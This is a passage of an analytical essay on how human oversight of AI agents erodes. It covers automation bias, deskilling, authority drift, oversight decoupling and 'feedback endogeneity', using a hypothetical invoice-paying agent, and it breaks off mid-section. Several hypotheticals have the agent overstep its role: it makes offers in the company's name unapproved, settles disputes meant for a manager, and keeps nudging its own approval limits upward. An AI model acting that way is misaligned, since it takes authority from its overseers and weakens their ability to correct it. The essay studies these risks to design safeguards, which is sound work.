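# Governing human-AI teams as AI capabilities grow: finding where alignment erodes and which safeguards keep working

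## Human-AI teams and what it means for them to stay aligned

In a human-AI team, one or more people and one or more AI systems work on a shared task and depend on each other's work. Until recently, the AI in such a team mostly produced one answer at a time, such as a risk score or a suggested diagnosis, and a person decided what to do with it. An AI agent instead pursues a goal over several steps, uses tools such as email or a payment system, and revises its plan as it goes. The people responsible for the work therefore have to keep track of both what the agent has done and what it is about to do.

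A human-AI team is aligned as long as what the AI does and is about to do agrees with the intentions of the responsible people. AI researchers often use the word more narrowly. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) uses a common definition in which alignment means making AI systems act according to our preferences, which makes it a property of the system. A team can lose alignment even if the AI system stays the same, for instance when the people change their policy and nobody changes the agent's instructions. Erosion is a gradual loss of alignment, or of the ability to notice that loss, without any single visible failure.

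### From tool to teammate

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review written with military operations in mind, counts an AI system as a team member if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can function interdependently with the other members. The system need not resemble a person. According to the review, teams of people and animals are often a better comparison than all-human teams, because the partners have such different strengths. Calling an AI system a "teammate" also doesn't settle who is in charge, since the review treats control as a separate matter that depends on the task.

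An AI system on an interdependent team must do more than produce competent output. The National Academies describe a study of three-member crews controlling a remotely piloted aircraft, in which one member was a computer program. The program could communicate with its human teammates in a restricted form of English, but it did not anticipate what they would need to know, so they had to ask, which delayed the work on each target. Over time, the people adopted the program's habits and coordination broke down across the crew.

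In a hypothetical company's finance team, a clerk keeps the supplier records, a finance manager answers for what the company pays, and an AI agent checks and pays supplier invoices. For each invoice, the agent looks up the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, compares quantities and prices, checks the bank details against the clerk's file and schedules the payment. If something doesn't match, it writes to the supplier or asks the clerk. Older software would have read the invoice and filled in a form, but the agent has its own role, and its work and the clerk's depend on each other. An out-of-date supplier file can lead the agent to make a wrong payment, and a careless email from the agent can leave the clerk with an angry supplier.

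The case is worrying because the agent can make payments. IMDA, the Singapore regulator that published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, lists making a payment among the abilities that are "double-edged swords". Humans and AI may also work together poorly. Ilievski and colleagues noted in 2024 that, in many domains, human-AI teams did worse than the best AI model or the best human working alone.

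### What each member of the team needs to know

Researchers who study human teams already have a vocabulary for this problem. The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting how they will develop in the near future.

Suppose a printing firm that has supplied the company for years sends an invoice with a new bank account number. At the level of perception, a person or agent on the team has to notice that the number differs from the one on file. For the agent, perceiving means only that the number is among the data it reads and compares. Comprehension is working out what the change means. The printer may have moved to another bank, or a fraudster may be writing in the printer's name, and the sender's address and the tone of the covering email are evidence of which is true.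 Projection is predicting what will happen next. If the company pays today and the account is fraudulent, the money will be hard to recover. If it waits, it may lose a discount and annoy a good supplier. Projection also includes predicting what teammates will do, as when the manager expects the agent to hold the payment until the clerk has phoned the printer.

The National Academies use Endsley's definition of team situation awareness, which is the degree to which every member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. If the agent has recorded the new account number but the clerk who should make the call doesn't know about it, the team's situation awareness falls short, however much information the team holds in total. Shared situation awareness covers only what members need in common. The clerk and the agent both need to know that the payment is on hold, but the agent doesn't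 need the clerk's memory of how the printer's owner sounds on the phone.

*Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, a webinar summary, presents Endsley's account of awareness in teams with AI, which covers awareness of the task, the agent and the teamwork. Endsley also distinguishes transparent displays from explanations, which designers easily confuse. A transparent display shows what the system is doing now and will do next, while explanations mostly cover past decisions and help people build a general understanding of how the system works. For example, an explanation of why an agent paid last week's invoice is of little help to a manager who wants to know which payments it will make this afternoon.

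The National Academies list whether models of human teaming suit human-AI teams at all as a gap in the research. They also cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, in settings that included military operations and aviation. That is a substantial body of work, and situation awareness has tested methods of measurement, which vaguer notions such as "shared understanding" lack. But we can't tell from this count how often researchers looked for a link and found none.

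### Three things an agent makes uncertain

*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps Endsley's three levels but questions an assumption that usually comes with them. Members of a human team compare what they expected with what happened and correct their understanding, so they grow closer over time. This works if what they are trying to understand stays reasonably stable. According to Lou and colleagues, agents disrupt this stability in three ways.

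Nobody can fully specify an agent's course of action when a task begins, because the agent chooses and revises its steps as results come in. Suppose an invoice lists 40 laptops but the warehouse recorded 38. The agent might hold the invoice, query the warehouse, or pay for 38 and write to the supplier proposing to settle the rest next month. All three are defensible, but the last makes an offer in the company's name before the manager has seen the discrepancy. Lou and colleagues call this trajectory uncertainty, and it arises while the agent is carrying out a single task.

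*The grounding of outputs.* An agent produces fluent explanations whose basis in evidence may be hard to establish. For example, an agent might explain an invoice that is 6% higher than the order with the note "Price increase agreed under the framework contract." The note reads equally well whether or not the contract contains such a clause. This epistemic uncertainty applies to every output, even when the agent's plan and settings have not changed since the day before.

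*The goals and limits that govern behaviour.* An agent can act on a different policy from one week to the next, even though people still call it the same agent. The developer may update the underlying model, an administrator may give the agent access to another tool, or its stored memory of past cases may change what it gives weight to. In the invoice team, the agent may have a record that the manager approved the printer's last thirty invoices without question, and so stop flagging small discrepancies from that supplier, though no one decided it should. Lou and colleagues call this regime uncertainty. It is the most awkward of the three for a manager, because past experience with the agent is normally the best guide to what it will do, but that experience may be with a policy the agent no longer follows.

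Their paper is a commentary that draws on earlier studies of automation, algorithmic advice and teamwork, and it reports no experiment on teams with agents. It also covers only one person working with one agent, which is simpler than even the small finance team here. The three uncertainties are therefore best read as places to look for trouble. Estimating how often each one causes trouble in practice requires other evidence.

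### Agreement on today's payment

If the path, the evidence and the governing goals can all shift, agreement about one result is weak evidence that a team is aligned. Lou and colleagues propose a more demanding standard called projection congruence, which is the degree to which the people and the AI expect events to unfold in similar ways and give similar weight to competing objectives over time.

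In the printer example, an invoice for £18,400 arrives a week before the change of bank account. It matches the order and the delivery record, the account number is the usual one, and the printer offers a 2% discount for payment by the end of the day. The agent proposes to pay and the manager agrees, so anyone who audited the decision would find no disagreement between them.

Yet the manager ranks fraud prevention above speed, while the agent's instructions and past feedback have led it to rank prompt payment and discounts first. Both rankings favour paying this invoice, so nobody sees the difference. The invoice with the new account number then arrives, for the same amount and with the same £368 discount. The manager expects the agent to hold the payment until the clerk has telephoned. Instead, the agent emails the address on the invoice, gets a confirmation within minutes and pays. If the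 invoice was fraudulent, the confirmation came from the fraudster, and the company lost £18,032 because of a difference in priorities that already existed a week earlier, when everybody approved the same payment.

Ilievski and colleagues defend a weaker standard. They hold that it is enough for effective teaming if a learnt model's output agrees with human concepts, even if the process behind it does not. This seems right for a model that sorts skin images into benign and malignant. A doctor can judge each result before acting on it, and it matters little whether the model reached it as a doctor would. The standard works poorly for an agent with access to a bank account, because the money may be gone before anyone can inspect the result. A fixed rule, "hold every invoice with changed bank details", would have prevented the loss without anyone comparing rankings, and companies should have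 such rules. But the rule covers a danger that somebody foresaw, and companies give the work to an agent so that it also handles cases nobody wrote down.

Projection congruence has no established measure. Lou and colleagues suggest comparing how far ahead each side looks, how many alternatives it considers and how often it revises them, but they list suitable metrics as an open research question. Measuring the agent's side also requires a usable record of its planned next steps and priorities, which many systems do not provide. Even high congruence can be misleading. The aircraft crew drifted towards the program's habits, and a finance manager might similarly come to share the agent's preference for speed. The two would then expect the same next steps, even though both had departed from the company's fraud policy. Congruence is therefore evidence of alignment only while people's expectations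 still reflect what they are responsible for.

### Oversight, in the loop and on the loop

The usual remedy is to have a person oversee the AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because oversight is deliberate, noticing an odd payment by chance does not make a clerk an overseer. The company has to assign the role and train the person for it. The same person may use the agent for daily work and also oversee it, and oversight can run through several layers of an organisation.

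Overseeing an AI system has two parts, monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour and outputs with some benchmark. Gaube and colleagues give three conditions for it: the relevant cue must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. For example, the payment screen has to show that the printer's account number is new, and the manager has to spot this among the day's other entries and recognise it as a possible sign of fraud. Intervening means acting on what monitoring reveals, by correcting an output, halting a process or passing the case to someone else. The person intervening needs the authority and skill to act, and the action must still be feasible. A manager with the authority to stop any payment can't intervene if she first hears of it after the bank has sent the money, even though she can still monitor.

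Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This is the right test, but it is hard to apply. If the manager approves 400 invoices and stops none, the agent may have made no mistakes, or the manager may have missed them all. They tried out their framework in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, where it helped to clarify who was responsible for what, but they did not measure whether harm fell.

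A human can oversee an AI system in two ways. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, so no invoice goes out without the manager's consent. A human on the loop watches the system work and steps in when something looks wrong. For example, the agent pays on its own while the manager follows a live list and can stop the payment run. Some writers use "on the loop" for a weaker form of control. The National Academies use it for operations too fast or too large for anyone to catch an error beforehand, where people can only switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards.

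Approving every step takes a lot of the manager's time, though it sounds safer. At one minute each, 400 invoices take six hours and forty minutes. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. Users of agents seem to reach the same view on their own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's study of its coding agent, experienced users let the agent work for long stretches without approving each action, and interrupt it more often when something seems unusual.

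Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that a human makes the decision, as the European Data Protection Supervisor points out in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). If a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated. Police in Durham, England, used a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the score. A manager who clicks "approve" 400 times a day may be in much the same position.

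Lou and colleagues name two ways in which control can weaken while the work still looks fine, oversight decoupling and authority drift, and they urge organisations to find out where alignment is likely to erode before performance suffers. The finance team, like anyone who hands work to an agent, needs to know which safeguards would show, before a false invoice does, that the agent and the manager have begun to rank speed and fraud prevention differently. It also needs to know which of those safeguards would still work after the company replaced the agent with a more capable one that made fewer mistakes and gave more convincing explanations.

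## How alignment erodes as the AI becomes more capable

Suppose the finance manager approved a false invoice last month and the company wants to know why. She may have stopped reading the agent's notes closely, or, after a year of approving payments, she may no longer recognise a false invoice. The agent may have started settling queries that should have reached her, or followed priorities she didn't know about. The developer may also have updated the model the week before without announcing it. All of these causes look the same in the accounts, but they need different remedies. For example, a refresher course for the manager wouldn't fix a problem caused by the model update.

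### Five processes that look alike

| Process | What happens | What an observer would see | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling vigilance | People who could catch an error stop looking for it | Less time per case, and approvals that come as fast for odd cases as for ordinary ones | Loss of skill |
| Loss of skill | People can't catch the error even when they look | Worse results on cases they handle without the AI | Falling vigilance |
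| Authority drift | Decisions pass to the AI in practice, though nobody has formally handed them over | The agent's log shows it settling matters that the written rules leave to a person | Oversight decoupling |
| Oversight decoupling | People see and agree with the outputs but no longer follow, or control, how the AI decides | An overseer who reads everything but can't predict what the agent will do in a new case | Falling vigilance |
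| Change in the AI | An update, a new tool or stored memory alters its behaviour | Similar cases get different treatment before and after some date | Authority drift |

The manager may miss errors because she has become less vigilant or because she has lost the skill to spot them. To find out which, the company could give her a batch of old invoices without the agent's advice and tell her that some are false. If she finds the false ones, she still has the skill but had stopped using it.

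Authority drift concerns who decides, while oversight decoupling concerns whether that person understands the decision. Suppose a company's rules leave disputes with suppliers to a manager. Under authority drift, an AI agent that once drafted settlement offers for her now sends them itself, and she reads about them afterwards. Under oversight decoupling, she still approves every offer from a summary, but doesn't know that the agent gives better terms to suppliers who reply quickly. She could read every summary carefully and still miss this. Lou and colleagues coined the term "oversight decoupling" for cases where people can see the results but not the policy that produces them. They mention authority drift only in passing, in asking when agents that take on planning and prioritising weaken people's capacity for oversight.

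The processes can also reinforce one another. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research from several professions, describes a chain that starts with unclear roles. If nobody has settled who decides what, people may just click buttons, become complacent and lose track of the situation. With long use they also lose skill, and under time pressure they accept whatever the AI decides. Each link is plausible, but the chain is a conceptual model, and Ahmed and colleagues leave testing it to later research.

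### Falling vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to follow a wrong prompt or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Complacency, a closely related tendency, is monitoring a system too little because it usually works. A manager shows automation bias when she pays an odd invoice because the agent recommended it, and complacency when she stops opening the payment list because it has been fine for months. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made both kinds of mistake. Error rates reached about 55% even when the pilots had the information to catch the fault.

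*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, gives a simple model of why a better AI might make this worse. A recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good, and an AI supplies a score between 0 and 1. The recruiter can accept what the score implies or investigate, which takes effort but always gives the right answer. Investigating is therefore worth the effort only when the score leaves enough doubt.

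Suppose half of all candidates are good, and a correct decision is worth 1 and an investigation costs 0.1. The recruiter will then investigate whenever she is less than 90% sure. In the model, the probability that a candidate with score *s* is good is

*s*^(*a*−1) / [*s*^(*a*−1) + (1−*s*)^(*a*−1)],

where *a* measures the AI's precision. For a score of 0.8 and a precision of 2, this comes to 80%, so the recruiter investigates and is always right. If the precision rises to 3, the same score implies 94%. She now accepts it without looking and is wrong about 6% of the time. The better AI has made the joint decision worse. As precision rises further, the errors shrink towards zero, so accuracy first falls and then recovers.

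The recruiter in this model doesn't check because the effort would outweigh the benefit to her, not because she is lazy. This is a problem for employers because the person who would do the checking often doesn't bear the loss from a missed error. A finance manager who skips a check saves a minute, but the company loses £18,000 if the invoice is fraudulent.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications for a software post that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was about 75% accurate, one that was about 85% accurate, or a benchmark that was almost always right. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the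 main analysis covers the other 32.

Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 85% AI spent about the same time, while those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer. The gap between the two AI groups therefore arose because the worse AI led recruiters to spend more time, not because the better AI led them to spend less than they would have alone.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Recruiters without AI were right 72.3% of the time, against roughly 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. If the two AIs had the same effect, a gap between them at least this large would appear by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also counts how confident the recruiters were, those with the worse AI did better by a margin at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The Harvard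 Business School AI Institute's summary, *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for time spent but too strong for accuracy.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions also praised the better AI more warmly, so the wording may have affected recruiters as much as the percentages did. Collins also argues that firms should remove people from simple predictions like these, because the 85% AI would have scored 85% if the recruiters had always followed it, and their involvement lowered accuracy by about ten points. This advice works when the target is a known test score. But a company employs an overseer partly for cases in which the AI pursues the wrong target, and no recruiter in the experiment faced such a case.

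### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that AI weakens professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors performed the examinations in both periods, and each had already done more than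 2,000 colonoscopies.

The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall by a statistically significant amount, and the number of advanced adenomas barely changed.

This was an observational before-and-after study, so other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The later patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, considers some such confounding likely. Zhou also notes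 that the study lacks data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends looking while drawing the camera back out. Busier clinics might well have shortened it.

The study's results for examinations with AI add to the doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they found without AI before it was introduced. The difference is not statistically significant, but it would be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time.

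Even if exposure to AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less vigilant rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They also argue that the skill of such experienced doctors was unlikely to change much within a few months for unrelated reasons. By the same argument, it would be a little surprising if AI had eroded their skill that fast. A doctor used to AI's help may look less carefully on days without it, and might recover quickly once someone pointed this out. The study therefore gives reason to worry about how experts perform without AI, but it can't show whether these doctors lost skill or vigilance.

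### The oversight paradox

The World Economic Forum article combines these worries into what it calls the oversight paradox. The argument has four premises:

1. Overseeing an AI system requires skill in the task it performs.
2. People keep that skill by practising the task.
3. When the AI performs the task, it takes over the practice.
4. A more capable AI takes over more of it.

It follows that a more capable AI will have weaker overseers.

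**Does overseeing require skill in the task?** *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the most relevant evidence. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly on AI that was not generative, and measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which was better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

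One set of experiments in the collection used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In sorting bird pictures, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was again 73% accurate, but people alone were 55% accurate and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule the AI. These results fit that explanation, though the meta-analysis did not measure that judgement directly.

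One objection is that reviewing may take different skills from doing. Many people who couldn't write a good contract can notice that it names the wrong company, and the finance clerk can compare an account number with the one on file without knowing any bookkeeping. But omissions leave nothing on the page to notice. The World Economic Forum article gives the example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and loses the intuition for spotting a strategic omission. To spot a missing clause, a reviewer has to know what should be there, and drafting contracts is a good way to learn that. The premise is therefore strong for errors that take judgement to recognise, but weak where the reviewer can check an independent record.

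**Does skill depend on practice, and does the AI take that practice away?** The case of the Polish doctors fits the claim that skill depends on practice better than the claim that AI takes practice away. They kept practising, with at least 648 examinations done without AI in three months, and even with the AI on they steered the camera and looked at the screen themselves. If their skill did fall, lack of practice doesn't fully explain it. How much practice people lose also depends on how their organisation divides the work, and it can have them do some of it unaided. Reviewing may itself be practice, at least when reviewers learn which of their judgements were wrong. A manager who approves 400 invoices and never learns which were bad gets very little practice.

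**Does a more capable AI take over more?** The article cites benchmarks as evidence that it does. On one set of doctoral-level science questions, the leading model's score rose from 39% in late 2023 to about 94% in 2026, compared with roughly 65% for human experts. Benchmarks measure what an AI can do, and organisations may delegate more or less than that. The tendency is still hard to doubt, since a company that buys a better agent usually wants it to do more of the work.

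The premises are plausible to varying degrees, so the argument is best read as a warning about a likely tendency. Its conclusion is also about the strength of oversight, not the amount of harm. If a new agent makes a tenth as many errors and the manager catches half as large a share of them, far fewer bad payments get through. The paradox matters most where the remaining errors are rare and very costly, or where the AI is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

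Newer research finds the same problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for, read and pool studies of generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. It is lower than the −0.23 reported in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap and the studies are almost entirely different, so the difference doesn't establish a decline. The combination did better when people and AI handled separate parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further experiments. They also caution that their estimates don't establish how working with AI affects skill over time, which is what the paradox is about.

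### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Most of these experiments gave people one piece of advice at a time. The largest body of data on how people supervise agents that act over many steps comes from a developer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, its coding agent. By default at the time, users had to approve each action, but they could switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

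Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a drop in vigilance. Beginners who approve every step have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

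This reading is reasonable, and the figures are evidence against the idea that experienced users simply stop supervising. But they don't show that the new way of supervising catches as many errors as the old one. Rates per turn can mislead, because an agent that runs without approval may do more in each turn. Suppose a beginner's turns contain 10 actions and an expert's contain 30. If the beginner interrupts 5% of turns and the expert interrupts 9%, the beginner interrupts once every 200 actions and the expert only once every 333.

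Not every interruption is a correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had what they needed. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

Other figures from Anthropic fit either reading. When its own staff used the agent, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That fall may have been fully justified, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less correcting. Among customers who build their own agents on the company's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. This is more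 worrying, because a person would find it hardest to work out afterwards what had happened on a complex task.

To tell erosion from better supervision, researchers would need to count the errors that users missed, and records of approvals and interruptions don't include those. The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that experienced users changed how they supervise. Nobody has shown whether they became better or worse at it.

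Whether a change counts as authority drift also depends on who made it. A programmer who switches on auto-approval has knowingly delegated those decisions, so for her it isn't drift. For her employer, who may never have agreed to it, it could well be. The case has since become less clear because the setting no longer depends only on the user's choice. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), announced in August, an automated check now reviews actions by default on most plans, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. The February figures therefore describe people who had to choose to give up step-by-step approval, which many users today would have to choose to restore.

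### Why repeated interaction can widen the gap

Working together usually helps human teammates sort out their misunderstandings, but Lou and colleagues argue that it can drive humans and AI agents further apart.

One reason is that an agent's early commitments limit what can happen later, and it may revise its plan faster than a person can follow. Say the finance agent reads a dispute over damaged paper as a request for a discount, and offers the printer 5% off. By the time the manager learns that the company wanted replacement paper, the printer has accepted the offer and adjusted its next two invoices, and the agent has updated the forecast. She may decide that undoing all this isn't worth the trouble, and the agent's misreading then becomes company policy. Quick agreement can make this worse, since the team stops considering alternatives sooner.

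A team can also drift a long way through a series of steps that each look reasonable. Suppose the agent accepts price differences of up to 1% without asking. Each month it notes that nobody has objected and proposes raising the limit by half a percentage point, and the manager agrees. After eight months the limit is 5%. If the company receives £200,000 of invoices a month, the monthly overcharging that could pass without question has grown from £2,000 to £10,000. The manager would probably have refused if the agent had proposed 5% at the start.

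The manager's approvals in this example are also poor feedback. The agent treats them as evidence of what she wants, but she was responding to its proposals and its account of how well the last change had gone. Lou and colleagues use the term "feedback endogeneity" for this problem, in which an agent learns from human responses that its earlier outputs have shaped. More rounds of this feedback can make the manager and the agent more confident without bringing them closer to what the company intended.

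Finally, corrections go out of date when goals shift. In spring the manager tells the agent to pay small suppliers early because several are short of cash. By autumn the company itself is short of cash, and its priority is to conserve it. If the agent still applies the spring correction, it is following an instruction that no longer reflects what she wants. The agent may also change how it weighs speed against cost, so that a fix she made months ago no longer has the effect she remembers.

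These arguments are theoretical, and how often such things happen in real teams is unknown, but there is experimental evidence that people become more like an AI they work with. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), people answered customer complaints with ChatGPT, which the researchers had set to write either warmly or formally. Each participant then discussed the work face to face with another person, and the AI's style of language carried over into that conversation. In a second experiment, teams of three or four solved a problem with a voice assistant, which affected the teams' shared vocabulary, what they paid attention to and how they understood the task. Such effects appeared even when people said they had little trust in the AI. A sceptical manager may therefore still pick up the agent's way of describing a problem. If she starts to call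 every unexplained charge a "timing difference" because the agent does, the two will agree more often, and she will be less likely to ask what the charge was for.

### When the AI itself changes

An agent can also change while the people stay the same. Lou and colleagues list updates, new tools, memory, and changes to the standing instructions and safety policies that govern the agent. Some of these changes come from outside, such as a developer's new release, and others arise from the agent's work with its users. An update tends to show up as a sudden break in the record, but memory can shift behaviour gradually, which makes its effects much harder to distinguish from authority drift.

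A change in the AI can look like a loss of skill in the overseer. Suppose the agent makes 20 errors in every 1,000 invoices. Fifteen are wrong totals, which the manager always spots, and five are subtle misreadings of contracts, of which she spots one. She catches 16 out of 20, or 80%. An update then eliminates the wrong totals. She still catches one of the five subtle errors, so her catch rate drops to 20%. Her skill is the same and four bad payments get through as before, but someone who tracked only the catch rate would conclude that she needs retraining.

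Other agents can also influence how an agent behaves. Ahmed and colleagues point out that one agent's output often becomes another's input, so an error can spread and grow along the chain, making the failure hard for people to notice or trace to its source.

For the finance team, this would matter as soon as the company added a second agent, such as one that reconciles bank statements. If that agent wrongly marked difficult items as "matched", the payment agent might treat those payments as confirmed and stop raising queries about them, even though nobody had updated it or given it new tools or instructions. The company would not find this problem by testing the payment agent on its own.

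## What makes a governance mechanism resilient

A resilient safeguard keeps its protective effect as the AI grows more capable, or visibly signals that it no longer does. The definition includes safeguards that fail visibly because a company can replace a safeguard it knows has failed, but will keep relying on one if it doesn't know. The signal also has to come early enough to be useful, which it doesn't if the finance team first learns that it paid an impostor when the real printer calls about the missing payment.

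Resilience differs from robustness and flexibility. Suppose the finance manager must approve every payment above £10,000. The rule is robust if it withstands the stresses its designers expected, such as twice as many invoices at the end of the year. It may still fail if the agent starts agreeing instalments with suppliers and pays an £18,000 bill as two payments of £9,000. The rule is flexible if the company can easily lower the limit to £5,000, but people may not notice when the limit needs lowering.

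A rule can stay in the handbook long after it has stopped protecting anyone, for example when a manager approves everything without reviewing it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

### Stretching and breaking

*Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) groups engineers' uses of the word "resilience" around four ideas. The first is rebound, or recovery after a shock, as when the company gets its money back and restores the agent's old settings. The second is robustness. The third is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes a system past what it normally handles. A clerk who meets a new kind of false invoice might borrow two colleagues from purchasing and give up early-payment discounts for a week. The fourth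 is building an organisation so that it can keep adapting for years. In the finance team's company, this might mean that someone always has the budget and authority to redesign the checks when a new agent arrives.

Making a mechanism more resilient in one way can make it less resilient in another. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, written for the US military, gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but harder to replace after a storm. Similarly, a complex automated check may stop more false invoices than a phone call to the supplier, but take weeks to repair when it breaks.

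Graceful extensibility is the most useful of the four ideas for AI safeguards because of its opposite, brittleness. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes brittleness as a rapid collapse in performance when events push a system beyond its boundaries. Every system has boundaries because its resources are finite, and the people who run it tend to be overconfident about where those boundaries are. A system can reach a boundary through saturation, when current demands use up all its capacity to respond. If the manager needs a minute per invoice and has 400 minutes a day, she can keep up with 390 invoices a day but falls behind at 410. Unless someone helps her, she has to let the queue grow or spend less time on each invoice. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes the same problem at Nasdaq, where an AI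 system for market surveillance can produce hundreds of high-risk alerts per second and surges can overwhelm the people who review them.

Woods draws on case studies of people handling surprises in places such as emergency departments, space shuttle mission control and web companies. None of these cases involved AI agents, so applying the ideas to human-AI teams is an analogy, though a reasonable one. In the cases, the ability to adapt came mainly from people. If suppliers start splitting their bills to stay under a payment limit, for example, someone has to notice. Judging whether a rule is resilient therefore requires looking at the people who maintain it as well as its wording.

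### Why safeguards weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) explained how organisations become unsafe while everyone in them does their job. He pictured work as taking place within three boundaries. Past the first the company goes bankrupt, past the second the staff have more work than they can bear, and past the third the work is unsafe. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and workers find easier ways to do things to stay away from the second. Both pressures push the work towards the third.

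Rasmussen's example is the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. Separate decisions about the ship's equipment, its load, passenger numbers, harbour procedures and the timetable each made sense to the people who took them, but nobody could see how they combined. When a system is this close to the boundary, an ordinary lapse can set off an accident. Rasmussen argues that without that lapse, another would probably have set it off later.

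Several layers of defence can hide the drift, because when one layer fails, the others still hold and the failure has no visible effect. In the finance team, the clerk may stop telephoning suppliers because the manager reviews every payment. The manager skims the list because the agent compares the bank details with the clerk's file, and the agent treats the file as correct because the clerk is supposed to have telephoned. The company nominally has three checks, but no one verifies that the account belongs to the supplier.

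Rasmussen supports this account with court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Chernobyl and other disasters. Because these reports cover only organisations that had accidents, we can't use them to work out how many others drifted just as far without one, or noticed the drift and corrected it. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift he described under a variety of scenarios. This shows that the pressures could produce the drift, but not how common it is.

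Rasmussen's account also gives reason to doubt that adding a safety margin will work, because he expects people to adapt to a wider margin and use it up. For example, if a new agent makes fewer mistakes, the company may halve the time the manager spends on checks. He thinks a more promising approach is to make the boundary visible to the people working near it and let them practise dealing with it. He writes that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel", so this approach requires measurement.

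### The arithmetic of missed harm

How much harm gets past a safeguard depends on four quantities:

missed harm = actions × share that are harmful × share not caught × average severity

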